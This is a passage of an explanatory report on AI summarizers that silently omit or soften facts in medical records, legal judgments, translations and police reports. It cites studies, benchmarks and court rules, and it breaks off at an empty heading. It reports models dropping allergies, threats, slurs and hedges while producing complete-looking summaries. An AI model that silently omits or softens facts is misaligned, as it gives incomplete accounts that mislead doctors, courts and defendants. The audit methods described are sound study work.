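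Dai and colleagues were looking for refusals, but the same setup could find silent omissions. A file-comparison program could check each repeated passage for missing or altered sentences. But a model that repeats everything might still be selective when it summarizes, so an auditor would need to test both tasks.

To compare models, the auditor could give them all the same report and word limit. The auditor would check each summary against a list of key facts from the report instead of the 80% consensus, so a fact that every model dropped would still count as missing. Comparing retention gaps across the models would show whether one system's gap was unusual.

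With a reasoning model, the auditor could check which key facts appear in the reasoning and which appear in the summary. If the arson threat is in the reasoning but not the summary, the model must have received it, so a faulty file extractor can't have caused the omission. The omission could still be ordinary shortening, because reasoning often covers more than the final text. The auditor would therefore compare how often neutral and sensitive facts in the reasoning also appear in the summary.

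Testing whether a model omits facts more selectively in some languages requires professional translations of the same document. Models may lose more of everything in a language they handle poorly, so the share of facts kept would be misleading on its own. Suppose a model keeps 80% of neutral facts and 70% of sensitive ones in German, and 60% and 50% in Zulu. Its Zulu summaries omit more overall, but the gap between neutral and sensitive facts is 10 points in both languages, so there is no sign that it is more selective in Zulu.

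Testing from several countries is simpler, because the tester can keep the document, language and model the same. A consistent difference between countries over repeated runs would suggest that the provider applies different rules or serves a different version of the model in each one. It would not show whether a government had required this.

### When the user wants material removed

Sometimes selective omission is the task. A company releasing its emails may need to remove confidential deals and keep everything else. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, test this with 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. They wrote 187 confidentiality policies and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts, marking which ones each policy protects. They then score two things:

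- security = sensitive facts removed / all sensitive facts
- utility = other facts kept / all other facts

Since the coverage of sensitive facts is 100% minus security, the difference in coverage between the two kinds of fact is:

gap = security + utility − 100%

This version does not match facts by salience, because whether a fact should be removed depends only on the policy. A perfect redactor would score 100 points, and one that deleted facts at random would score about zero. The table applies the formula to some of the published results. Masking deletes sensitive words and phrases, while rewriting has the model write a new version without the protected information.

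| Model and method | Security | Utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, masking | 41.8% | 75.8% | 17.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini, one rewrite | 63.4% | 57.2% | 20.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% | 18.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% | 28.1 points |

Two rewrites by GPT-5-mini gave the best security of any combination tested but also destroyed 62% of the information that should have stayed. The gap hardly changed, which means the model was mostly deleting more of everything rather than choosing better what to delete. Claude Sonnet 4's 28.1 points was the highest among the 33 combinations of model and method. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

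The needless losses would be easy to miss. With GPT-4.1, utility fell from 82.0% with masking to 44.4% after two rewrites, but a separate faithfulness score stayed above 99%. The security and utility scores also don't measure whether the output marks what was removed. A rewritten email can read like a complete one, so a company that wants readers to know about removals would have to check separately for notices of them.

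Models also make the opposite mistake and reveal what the user asked them to leave out. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested this on hospital records and refugee cases. The public versions of these documents are anonymous, so the researchers inserted invented names, dates and other personal details. They asked models for summaries that would not identify anyone, and had two doctors write such summaries for 74 of the hospital records.

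The doctors revealed the patient's gender at a rate of 4%, always through pronouns, compared with 8% for GPT-4o, 16% for DeepSeek-Chat and 26% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o also revealed locations at a rate of 12%, while the doctors revealed none. Hughes and colleagues got particularly good results by having a model summarize the document before removing personal details. Ordinary shortening may help here, since a summary usually contains fewer personal details to find.

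## What do omissions in medical records look like, and how much harm do they do?

Omissions in medical records often look like normal findings. Doctors don't list every condition a patient doesn't have, so a summary that mentions no heart murmur suggests the heart sounded normal, and one that mentions no allergies suggests penicillin is safe. If an AI system left out the murmur or the allergy, the next doctor will be misled, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

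Doctors record normal results such as "no fever" or "abdomen soft" when they help to rule something out. If the record omits "no fever", the next doctor can't tell whether the patient had no fever or nobody took a temperature.

The full record might settle the question, but reading it takes time. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that clinical notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing one patient's chart. A doctor in a hurry may read only the latest summary. If the doctor writes a new note from that summary, the note repeats the omission in the record and may become the source for another AI summary.

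### What GPT-4 left out of emergency summaries

The most detailed count comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-4 write a discharge summary from the emergency doctor's note for each of 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco hospital. The median note was about 800 words long and the median summary 235. Two junior emergency doctors checked each summary against its note, and a senior colleague settled disagreements they couldn't resolve.

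The study found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information, 42% contained hallucinations, and 10% contained statements that contradicted the note. Only a third had no errors.

The reviewers' comments describe 64 omissions. The largest group was 13 abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur. Eight were scans or X-rays. Two summaries left out allergies, and others left out a known blood clot in the lung, a course of antibiotics, and the detail that a patient's chest pain had become constant.

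The hallucination figure is probably higher than it would be in normal use. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations were GPT-4's guesses at the missing words. A hospital using its own complete records wouldn't have that problem, so omissions might outnumber hallucinations by more than they did here.

A senior emergency doctor then scored every error for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57 overall, 0.67 for omissions, 0.42 for hallucinations and 0.70 for contradictions. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. Two were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had called out the stroke team, and another left out the patient's eye pressure measurement. The third, which scored 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with a probable stroke when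 the patient had a migraine.

Williams and colleagues excluded patients who were admitted to the hospital, so these scores come only from people well enough to leave the emergency department. The same kinds of omission might be more dangerous in sicker patients.

### Comparing counts from different studies

Kahl and colleagues studied a summarizer built into the record system of Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software. In 2024, ten doctors tried it on recent patients' records and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and found 46 about missing information and five about hallucinations or errors. In one case, the summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes included this.

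The doctors wrote down what they happened to notice and didn't search each summary for errors. Some rated a summary positively but described a problem with it in their comments, so a hospital that collected only the ratings would have missed those problems.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked much more text. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. In most, GPT-4 wrote notes from mock appointments with a family doctor. Two doctors checked every sentence of each transcript and note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

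| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 191 of 12,999 in the notes |
| Rate | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| Share judged major | 16.7% | 44% |
| Number judged major | 286 | 84 |

Across the 450 notes, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, because a typical note had far more omissions. A single hallucination was still more likely to cause harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude from the share of each error type that was major.

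More recent figures come from Stanford, where doctors used a tool to draft summaries of patients' hospital stays. Stanford University (2026) reports that the doctors could ignore the drafts but adopted them enthusiastically. According to TechTarget, the tool wrote 1,274 summaries in ten weeks, and the doctors gave safety feedback on 100. They reported omissions in 25% of those, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

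It would be a mistake to rank these systems by their percentages. Converting the figures to omissions per document reverses part of the order:

| Source | Reported figure | What it counts | Omissions per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notes | 47% | Summaries with at least one omission | 0.64 |
| Patients' charts | 46 | Comments on 147 summaries | 0.31 |
| Mock consultations | 3.45% | Transcript sentences | 3.8 |
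| Stanford hospital stays | 25% | Summaries with a reported omission | At least 0.25 |

The study with the lowest percentage, 3.45%, found the most omissions per document. Its percentage is low because a transcript has about 110 sentences, many of which don't belong in a note. The figure also combines results from very different set-ups, including notes written by clinicians and an attempt to repair a note that already contained errors.

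The studies also had different standards for what a summary should include. Asgari and colleagues counted any clinically relevant sentence that was missing from the note, while the emergency reviewers judged what belonged in a short discharge summary. These reviewers initially agreed less often about omissions (91.9%) than about hallucinations (93.6%). Williams and colleagues attributed this to doctors' different preferences.

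Reported omission rates probably also depend on how hard reviewers look. Clinicians who checked *OmitEHR*'s lists of candidate omissions confirmed omissions in nearly every summary, while Stanford's doctors reported them in 25% of summaries in ordinary use. The summaries and standards were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The emergency, chart and consultation studies all used versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Their counts are useful for identifying what kinds of facts go missing, but not for estimating how often a 2026 model would omit them.

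### Reducing omissions with better instructions

Some omissions come from the prompt. Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 in one set of 25 notes by changing the prompt. They told GPT-4 to include every important negative finding, keep any quantities, and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. They also added an "unknown" status for medical problems that the transcript left unclear. These rules make a missing fact easier to see, because a reader who expects an allergy line will notice when there isn't one.

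In another series, similar rules and stricter headings cut major omissions from 61 to zero. However, the researchers kept revising their prompts on the same small collection of consultations, so the final version may do worse on new ones. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of notes having one.

Results were worse when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, which led to 47 major omissions. The second step could not recover facts that the first had missed. Fact lists helped the LLM judges that Fox and colleagues tested, but those judges used the list to check a finished note, not to replace the source.

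All the researchers on this study worked for Tortus, a company that develops AI note-writing tools, and they chose which errors counted as major.

### What ambient scribes don't record

An ambient scribe is a system that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It can lose information in the same ways as any other summarizer, and it also has no access to anything left unsaid.

In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, almost all the family doctors interviewed said the scribe didn't summarize the physical examination correctly, so they typed that section themselves. Several also said it occasionally missed essential information or risk factors, and one kept making his own notes because he couldn't rely on it. The study doesn't explain the examination errors, but doctors often examine a patient without describing what they find. Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors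 may miss vital body language cues* (2026) reports on a review that warned scribes may also miss body language and other non-verbal signs.

Comparing the note with the transcript can't reveal these losses, because the missing information isn't in the transcript either. If a patient said "I'm fine" while wincing, a note that accurately recorded everything in the transcript would still mislead the next doctor.

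Scribes can also drop a correction. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a second 2026 study, in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe omitted the change, so its note falsely recorded the thumb splint as applied.

There is still little evidence on how often such errors harm patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarizes a trial by Lukac and colleagues in which two scribes improved some measures of burnout but still made clinically significant errors. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review of 52 scribe studies, only four of which were randomized trials. Researchers repeatedly found omissions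 when they checked the notes, but hardly any of the real-world studies graded the harm. Studies of medical summaries in general also rarely assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients from a model's errors.

### Notes that the software never read

A summary can also be incomplete because the system received only part of the record. Bodanki and colleagues examined 706 summaries that an Epic tool produced in a seven-hospital group. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes and accuses the tool of "cherry-picking" the patient's history.

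That description is unfair because the model can't include facts from notes it never received. According to a trial registration on Syfrah, Epic's chart summarizer takes either recent notes automatically or notes the doctor selects, up to 24,000 characters or 30 notes. It is designed to summarize a subset. The 5.8% figure also doesn't mean that 94% of the information is missing, because hospital notes repeat one another and an old note about a healed fracture may be irrelevant.

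The limit is still dangerous if the doctor thinks the summary covers everything. A severe drug reaction from eight years ago may appear only in a note that the tool didn't read. Doctors can sometimes notice the limit. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, 27 comments concerned the amount of text the tool could handle, and one doctor complained that it had summarized only two notes. That version of the tool could process about 8,000 tokens, which is very little by current standards. A larger limit would help, but a hospital should also show which notes the summary used and how many it left out.

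Bodanki and colleagues found that when the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors who open the same patient's record could therefore see different facts. The researchers' automated detector flagged 11.79% of the statements it checked, but it searched for invented facts rather than omissions, so the study doesn't show how much the tool left out of the notes it did read.

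### Whether doctors catch the errors

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to correct an AI draft before signing it. The doctor who treated the patient is in a good position to do this because they may remember a fact the draft left out, but they also have to notice that it is missing from a polished page of text.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested an Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by doctors, and that senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. The researchers were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust well-written machine output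 and overlook its mistakes.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which doctors edited 48 of 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The wrong expansions were probably harder to notice because they looked like ordinary medical phrases, whereas an unsupported addition would stand out to a doctor who knew the case.

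The trial reports no figure for omissions, which give a reader even less to notice than a wrong abbreviation does. In the study of AI-drafted messages that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors missed most of the omissions and most of the factual errors.

Reviewers found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in any of the 117 final records in the children's trial, in either the AI group or the ordinary group. Families in the two groups also understood their instructions equally well. But the trial was too small to detect a rare harm and did not follow the children's health over the long term.

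### Frequent errors with low harm scores

The harm ratings suggest that omissions usually do little harm. The emergency reviewer rated their harm at 0.67 out of 7 on average, and the doctors in the consultation study judged 83% of them minor. Stanford's doctors saw no potential for harm in 88% of unedited summaries. They thought one summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk. Most of the missing facts are the kind that human doctors also leave out.

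Human notes are the right standard for deciding whether to use these tools. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged four omissions and one other error. In their own comparison, clinicians left out less than GPT-4 but hallucinated slightly more. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that rushed doctors routinely write incomplete discharge summaries, and that AI drafts reduced the risks to patients afterwards.

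Although omissions in the emergency study had a low average harm score, they account for about 60% of the total. Multiplying the number of errors of each type by their average score gives about 43 points for omissions, 20 for hallucinations and 7 for contradictions. The calculation is rough, because it treats six errors that might cause distress as equal to one that might cause severe permanent injury.

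Total harm also depends on how often summaries are used. In January 2026, an Epic spokesperson said in an article reprinted by the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) that doctors used the company's patient summaries more than 16 million times a month. Nobody knows what share of those uses lead to harm through an omission. If it were one in 100,000, there would be 160 cases a month, but a study of 100 summaries would almost certainly find none.

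### Harm that comes later

The reviewers in these studies read one document alongside its source and estimated what might go wrong. Patients are at risk when their next doctor has only the summary. A reviewer can anticipate some of that harm, such as the danger of leaving out an allergy, but not every future decision that might depend on a missing fact.

GPT-4 left a blood clot out of one emergency summary, and the harm from that omission is hard to judge. If the patient had come in with a sprained ankle, a reviewer could reasonably call the clot unimportant to that visit. But two years later, another doctor might read the summary before prescribing estrogen, which raises the risk of clots. The omission would then matter a great deal, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect that the summary of an old ankle injury had left anything out.

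Repeated summarizing could make such losses more common. Suppose each new summary is based only on the last one and has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact. After ten summaries, the fact has about a 60% chance of surviving. Real records are safer because the original notes remain on file and a doctor can ask the patient. The risk is greatest for patients who can't answer, such as someone who arrives unconscious.

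There is little direct evidence about these delayed effects. The review *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that errors in summaries "may propagate misinformation", which is a reasonable concern but not a measured effect. *OmitEHR* cites studies from 2005 and 2007 to support its statement that omissions can delay care and increase the risk of adverse events, but those studies predate AI summaries. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients with no summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. But losing a whole summary is much worse than losing one line of it, and patients whose doctors never finished a summary may have differed in other ways.

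Researchers could test the effect of omissions more directly by giving one group of doctors the AI summary and another the full record, then asking both to treat the same simulated patient at a later visit. Differences in their decisions would show which omissions mattered, without relying on a reviewer's prediction.

### Abuse, self-harm and drug use

None of these clinician reviews measured whether AI systems soften accounts of abuse, self-harm or substance use. The closest evidence is three of the 64 omissions in the emergency study. One GPT-4 summary left out a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol (paracetamol), another a report of a suspicious injury, and a third a positive test for cocaine. The reviewer who noted the cocaine test called it "not extremely relevant".

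Three cases can't show that GPT-4 avoided these subjects. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 notes mentioned an overdose, violence or drugs, so we can't calculate how often the summaries kept such facts. GPT-4 also dropped many neutral facts, including chest X-rays and a gallbladder operation.

The usual error categories would also hide softening. If a note said "her husband punched her" and the summary said "she was injured at home", a reviewer might record an omission, an inaccuracy or no error at all. Asgari and colleagues group omissions by the part of the note they affect, such as current problems or medical history, so even consistently milder wording would not stand out. The gender-swapped care notes that Rickman studied can't show whether summaries soften accounts of domestic violence, because Rickman excluded notes that mentioned it.

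A hospital could look for the pattern in its own records by selecting notes that mention these subjects and recording whether each fact disappeared, became vaguer or kept its original force. It could then compare how often these facts were kept with how often neutral facts of similar importance were.

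## Why are silent edits a special danger in legal work and evidence?

Judges and juries rarely witness the events they rule on, so they rely on accounts such as witness statements, transcripts, translations and police reports. A few words missing from one of these can change the outcome of a case. Courts had this problem long before AI and developed rules against misleading omissions by interpreters, opposing lawyers and prosecutors. Most of these rules depend on somebody who knows the original and can object to an omission, which a clerk who reads only an AI translation can't do.

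### Rules that already forbid silent edits

Court interpreters have the strictest duty. Professional standards in the US federal courts require them to interpret completely and accurately, keeping the speaker's level of language and without altering, omitting or adding anything. Under a model code for state courts, this includes obscene, rambling and incoherent remarks, and even apparent mistakes. Interpreters can change the word order or replace an idiom where a literal version would distort the meaning, but they can't clean up an answer.

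This duty protects both the facts and the court's judgment of the witness. Jurors decide whether to believe a witness partly by how the witness speaks, so if a witness hesitates and swears in Polish, the interpreter should keep the hesitation and the swearing in English. A defendant who doesn't speak the court's language also needs to hear everything that everyone else in the room hears. Interpreters who realize they have made a mistake must correct it on the record, which discloses omissions that might otherwise go unnoticed.

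Under the rule of completeness, Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". If a prosecutor reads out "I hit him" from a defendant's interview, the defence can insist that the jury also hear the next words, "after he pulled a knife on me". Since December 2023, the rule has also covered unrecorded spoken statements, and the missing part can come in over a hearsay objection. The rule doesn't always require the whole document. The two sides, who have opposite reasons to look for gaps, and the judge work out which missing parts matter.

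Disclosure duties protect defendants from an opponent who controls the evidence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the prosecution had withheld a statement in which John Brady's companion admitted to the killing. The US Supreme Court held that suppressing favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later rulings extended the duty to evidence that only the police knew about. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose unused material that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence.

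Good faith is no excuse under *Brady*, which makes the rule a good fit for AI errors. If a prosecutor has a model summarize 5,000 text messages and the summary omits the one in which another man confesses, the defendant suffers the same harm whether the cause was trained caution, a faulty file extractor or ordinary shortening. But the prosecutor may never learn that the message exists. Lawyers who use software to select documents for disclosure can at least check a sample of the rejected ones, but a summary comes with no separate set of omitted sentences to check.

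Under Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use a summary to prove the contents of records too long to examine conveniently in court, but must make the originals available to the other side. An AI summary of a case file needs the same safeguard.

### Three small edits to one statement

The shopkeeper's statement shows how much can depend on a few words. Suppose the shop is in England and the clerk's AI translation goes into the case file with these changes:

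| Accurate translation | Wording in the file | Possible legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "called him a filthy gypsy bastard" | "made derogatory remarks" | Removes evidence that the assault was racially aggravated, which raises the maximum sentence for common assault from six months to two years |
| "said he would burn his family out" | "threatened him" | Hides a possible separate offence, threatening to damage property, with a maximum of ten years |
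| "I think it was Dean […] but the light was poor" | "It was Dean" | Makes a tentative identification look like a confident one |

The first two edits help the attacker, but the third could help convict an innocent man. When a case depends on a disputed identification, English judges must warn the jury that honest witnesses can be wrong and point out weaknesses such as bad light. If the identification is poor and nothing else supports it, they should stop the case. A police officer who reads "It was Dean" has no reason to look for other suspects, and a prosecutor who reads it has no reason to expect these problems at trial.

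The softened threat could also damage the shopkeeper's credibility. If he mentions the arson threat at trial, the defence can point out that his earlier statement to the police contained nothing so specific. He would appear to have embellished his story, even though he had told the police everything the first time. A bilingual lawyer could settle the matter by reading the Polish original, but only if somebody suspected the translation.

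Other evidence might repair some of this damage, since the boy also heard the threat and an investigator may interview the shopkeeper again. The risk is greatest when a witness has died, moved away or forgotten, because the written statement may then be the only account.

### Arguments missing from legal summaries

The most detailed measurements come from summaries of court judgments. Lawyers use these summaries to decide which earlier cases support their argument, and often read the full judgment only if the summary looks promising.

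*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 1,049 Canadian cases averaging about 4,400 words. Legal annotators had marked the sentences that state the issues, the court's reasons and its conclusions. These sentences made up only 7.7% of the judgments but 66.5% of the human-written summaries, so a good summarizer has to find a small amount of important text in a long document.

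ARC applies key-fact scoring one argument at a time, with an LLM judge marking each fact as present, missing or misstated:

- coverage of one argument = its facts correctly included in the summary / all its facts
- ARC score = average coverage across all the important arguments

Suppose a judgment has an issue with two facts, a reason with four and a conclusion with two. A summary that omits only three of the reason's facts scores (1 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or 0.75, when averaged by argument, but 5/8, or 0.63, when counted by fact. Averaging by argument therefore makes omissions from a reason with many facts look smaller.

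The table gives results for five of the eight models and for the human-written summaries:

| Summaries written by | ARC score | Facts missing | Facts misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.98 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.73 | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.72 | 28.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-8B | 0.61 | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.54 | 46.9% | 4.9% |

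All eight models omitted roughly eight to eleven times as many facts as they misstated. The prompt asked for a summary as long as the human one, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the omissions. The human summaries scored 0.98, but the list of important arguments seems to come from those same summaries, which would inflate their score. On 40 scientific articles, where readers had rated the importance of each sentence separately, human summaries scored only 0.84 and the best model 0.80.

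Models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman allowed for differences in length and position. This is a serious weakness for legal research. A conclusion that the plaintiff was 90% to blame for a car accident, for example, shows who won, but a lawyer with a similar case needs to know why, because later courts follow the reasoning of a decision and not just its result. Models also tended to cover later arguments in a judgment less well, but this effect would explain less than 5% of the variation between summaries.

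ARC scores are only a rough guide to what lawyers want. Two legal experts rated the coverage of 90 summaries. After the researchers removed three summaries on which the experts strongly disagreed, ARC scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the experts' average ratings. ARC also gives every fact in an argument the same weight and doesn't penalize padding.

In a follow-up, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored 0.74 on the same judgments, only slightly above the best of the earlier models. The main experiment trained small models on summaries written by a larger one. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this reduced missing facts from 30.0% to 17.4% and misstated facts from 11.9% to 9.1%. Ten training summaries were enough for most of the gain across the models tested.

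Training the same model on summaries by human experts lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.53. Elaraby and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from text similar to its own. They also warn that the smaller model may inherit the larger one's preferences. If the larger model habitually left out painful facts, the smaller one could learn to do the same even as its overall coverage improved. Neither paper compares how often summaries keep sensitive and neutral facts, or tests a leading 2026 model.

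There is less evidence on other legal documents. For example, Tong and colleagues' contract test measured whether models detect deleted lines when given both versions, not whether a contract summary keeps the important clauses.

In 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission also tested AI summaries, comparing Llama 2 with its own staff on five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers gave the human summaries 81% of the available points and the AI ones 47%. They scored qualities such as coherence and length as well as whether the summary picked up relevant passages, so the totals don't measure coverage alone. Llama 2 is also far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how AI summaries would perform for a regulator today.

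### Judges and AI summaries

Canadian courts use AI mainly for translation, transcription pilots and legal research, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Canada*. On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judges, released a second edition of its AI guidelines. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the 2024 edition aimed to raise awareness of the risks, while the new one encourages judges to use AI when consistent with judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

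Under the new guidelines, individual judges usually won't have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't disclose help from law clerks, translation software or spellcheckers. Courts as institutions have to be more open, and should be ready to explain what their AI systems do, how the courts evaluated them and what safeguards apply.

There is a good case for letting judges use these tools. One former litigator told Mach that AI could make courts more efficient, and asked why only Bay Street, the home of Toronto's big law firms, should benefit. Comparing the tools to law clerks is also fair up to a point, because clerks have always summarized documents for judges and left things out.

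*Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026), a legal ethics column, examines how the Council's guidelines treat summaries. Summaries deserve separate scrutiny because the lawyers in a case never see the ones a judge reads in private. Rule 106 and similar rules let a lawyer complete an excerpt that the other side has introduced, but nobody introduces a judge's private summary as evidence. If the summary leaves out the poor light at the bus stop, the judgment may not mention it either. The defence lawyer would then see a judgment that looks as though the judge had considered the light and found it unimportant.

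A model used throughout a court could also leave out the same kind of fact in every judge's cases, while a clerk's blind spot affects only one judge's. The Council's requirement that courts explain how they evaluated their systems could help, provided the evaluation measures omissions as well as invented citations.

Quebec's courts have set firmer limits. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that judges may use AI for some supporting tasks but not for judicial reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberation. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, adds that judges may have AI revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and may use it to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to characterize or analyse facts.

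A summary of testimony arguably falls on the forbidden side of that line, because choosing which facts to keep is a way of characterizing them. The permitted uses carry some risk too. A judge who searches a file for every mention of the lighting and gets three of the four can't tell that one is missing. When asked to rephrase taboo sentences, GPT-4o-mini softened most of them, so a slur quoted in a draft judgment might be softened too. That error would be much easier to catch, because the judge wrote the original.

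The usual advice is to compare AI-generated case summaries with the full text, as Federal Judicial Affairs Canada's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence Common Legal Research Tools* recommends. This is the safest approach, but it takes much of the time the summary saved. Checking only the passages a summary mentions would be quicker, but it wouldn't reveal a reason the summary left out.

Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* counts 21 courts with guidelines on generative AI for lawyers and litigants. Litigants without lawyers are especially exposed to errors because they may have nobody to check an AI translation. The law firm Lavery describes a Quebec landlord who, in a housing case, relied on ChatGPT translations that distorted the meaning of the province's Civil Code. He could have avoided the problem by using Quebec's official English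 version.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write the first draft of a police report from a transcript of the dialogue recorded by an officer's body camera. It doesn't use the video. If an officer silently pushed someone against a wall, the transcript would not mention the push. Ambient scribes have the same problem with physical examinations that the doctor doesn't describe aloud.

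The software puts bracketed placeholders in the draft where the officer might add observations. Like disclosed omissions, they show that something may be missing, but officers can simply delete them. The officer is supposed to correct the text, sign an acknowledgement that it is consistent with their recollection, and copy it into the department's records.

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, reported that the original draft disappears when the officer closes the window. It based this finding on police records and Axon's manuals. At a public discussion of the product, an Axon manager said that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

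Suppose a witness tells an officer "I think he had a knife", and the final report reads "The witness stated that he had a knife". The body-camera recording, if the department still has it, would show the missing words. But without the AI's draft, nobody could tell whether the AI dropped "I think" or the officer deleted it. This matters because a deliberate deletion by the officer could be misconduct in one case, while the same fault in the AI might affect thousands of reports.

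Even finding the affected reports can be difficult. According to EFF, Axon's logs recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but departments couldn't export a list of all the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said in response to a records request that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure line at the end of each one and could search for the product's name. Axon tracked the reports internally and exported the data for a Colorado department that had received a journalist's request.

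Axon defends Draft One as consistent with normal police practice. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company said that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains responsible for its contents. It also said that departments have long kept only the final version. An Axon director similarly compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects officers to save every version of a report as they type it.

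EFF replies that a report an officer types reflects one person's thinking, while a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and Axon's software. EFF has the better argument, because courts can question an officer about why a sentence changed, but the officer may not remember which sentences the software wrote, and nobody can question the software. Human review doesn't fully solve the problem, because officers may overlook an omission in a fluent draft, as doctors sometimes do. Axon also found a bug that had let officers bypass its review safeguards at least three times.

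The missing drafts could also matter for disclosure. If a draft included "the suspect said he was defending himself" and the officer removed the line, the defence would want to see both versions. But the US Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Bad faith would usually be hard to prove if a commercial product deleted the draft automatically.

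Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025, according to a later EFF article. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any police report written wholly or partly by generative AI, and requires the officer to certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure, and makes departments keep the first draft so that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final report. It also bans vendors from selling or sharing the information police give to the AI.

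Utah's law requires disclosure that AI was involved, but California's requires drafts to be kept, so readers can find out what the AI did. Before the California bill passed, EFF argued that Draft One could not comply because it was designed not to keep drafts. Researchers could also use saved drafts to measure the problem, by comparing a sample of them with the recordings to see what the AI left out, and with the final reports to see how much of it the officers restored.

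Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance. In their memo, they say they may change this policy as the technology improves.

### Survivors' testimony

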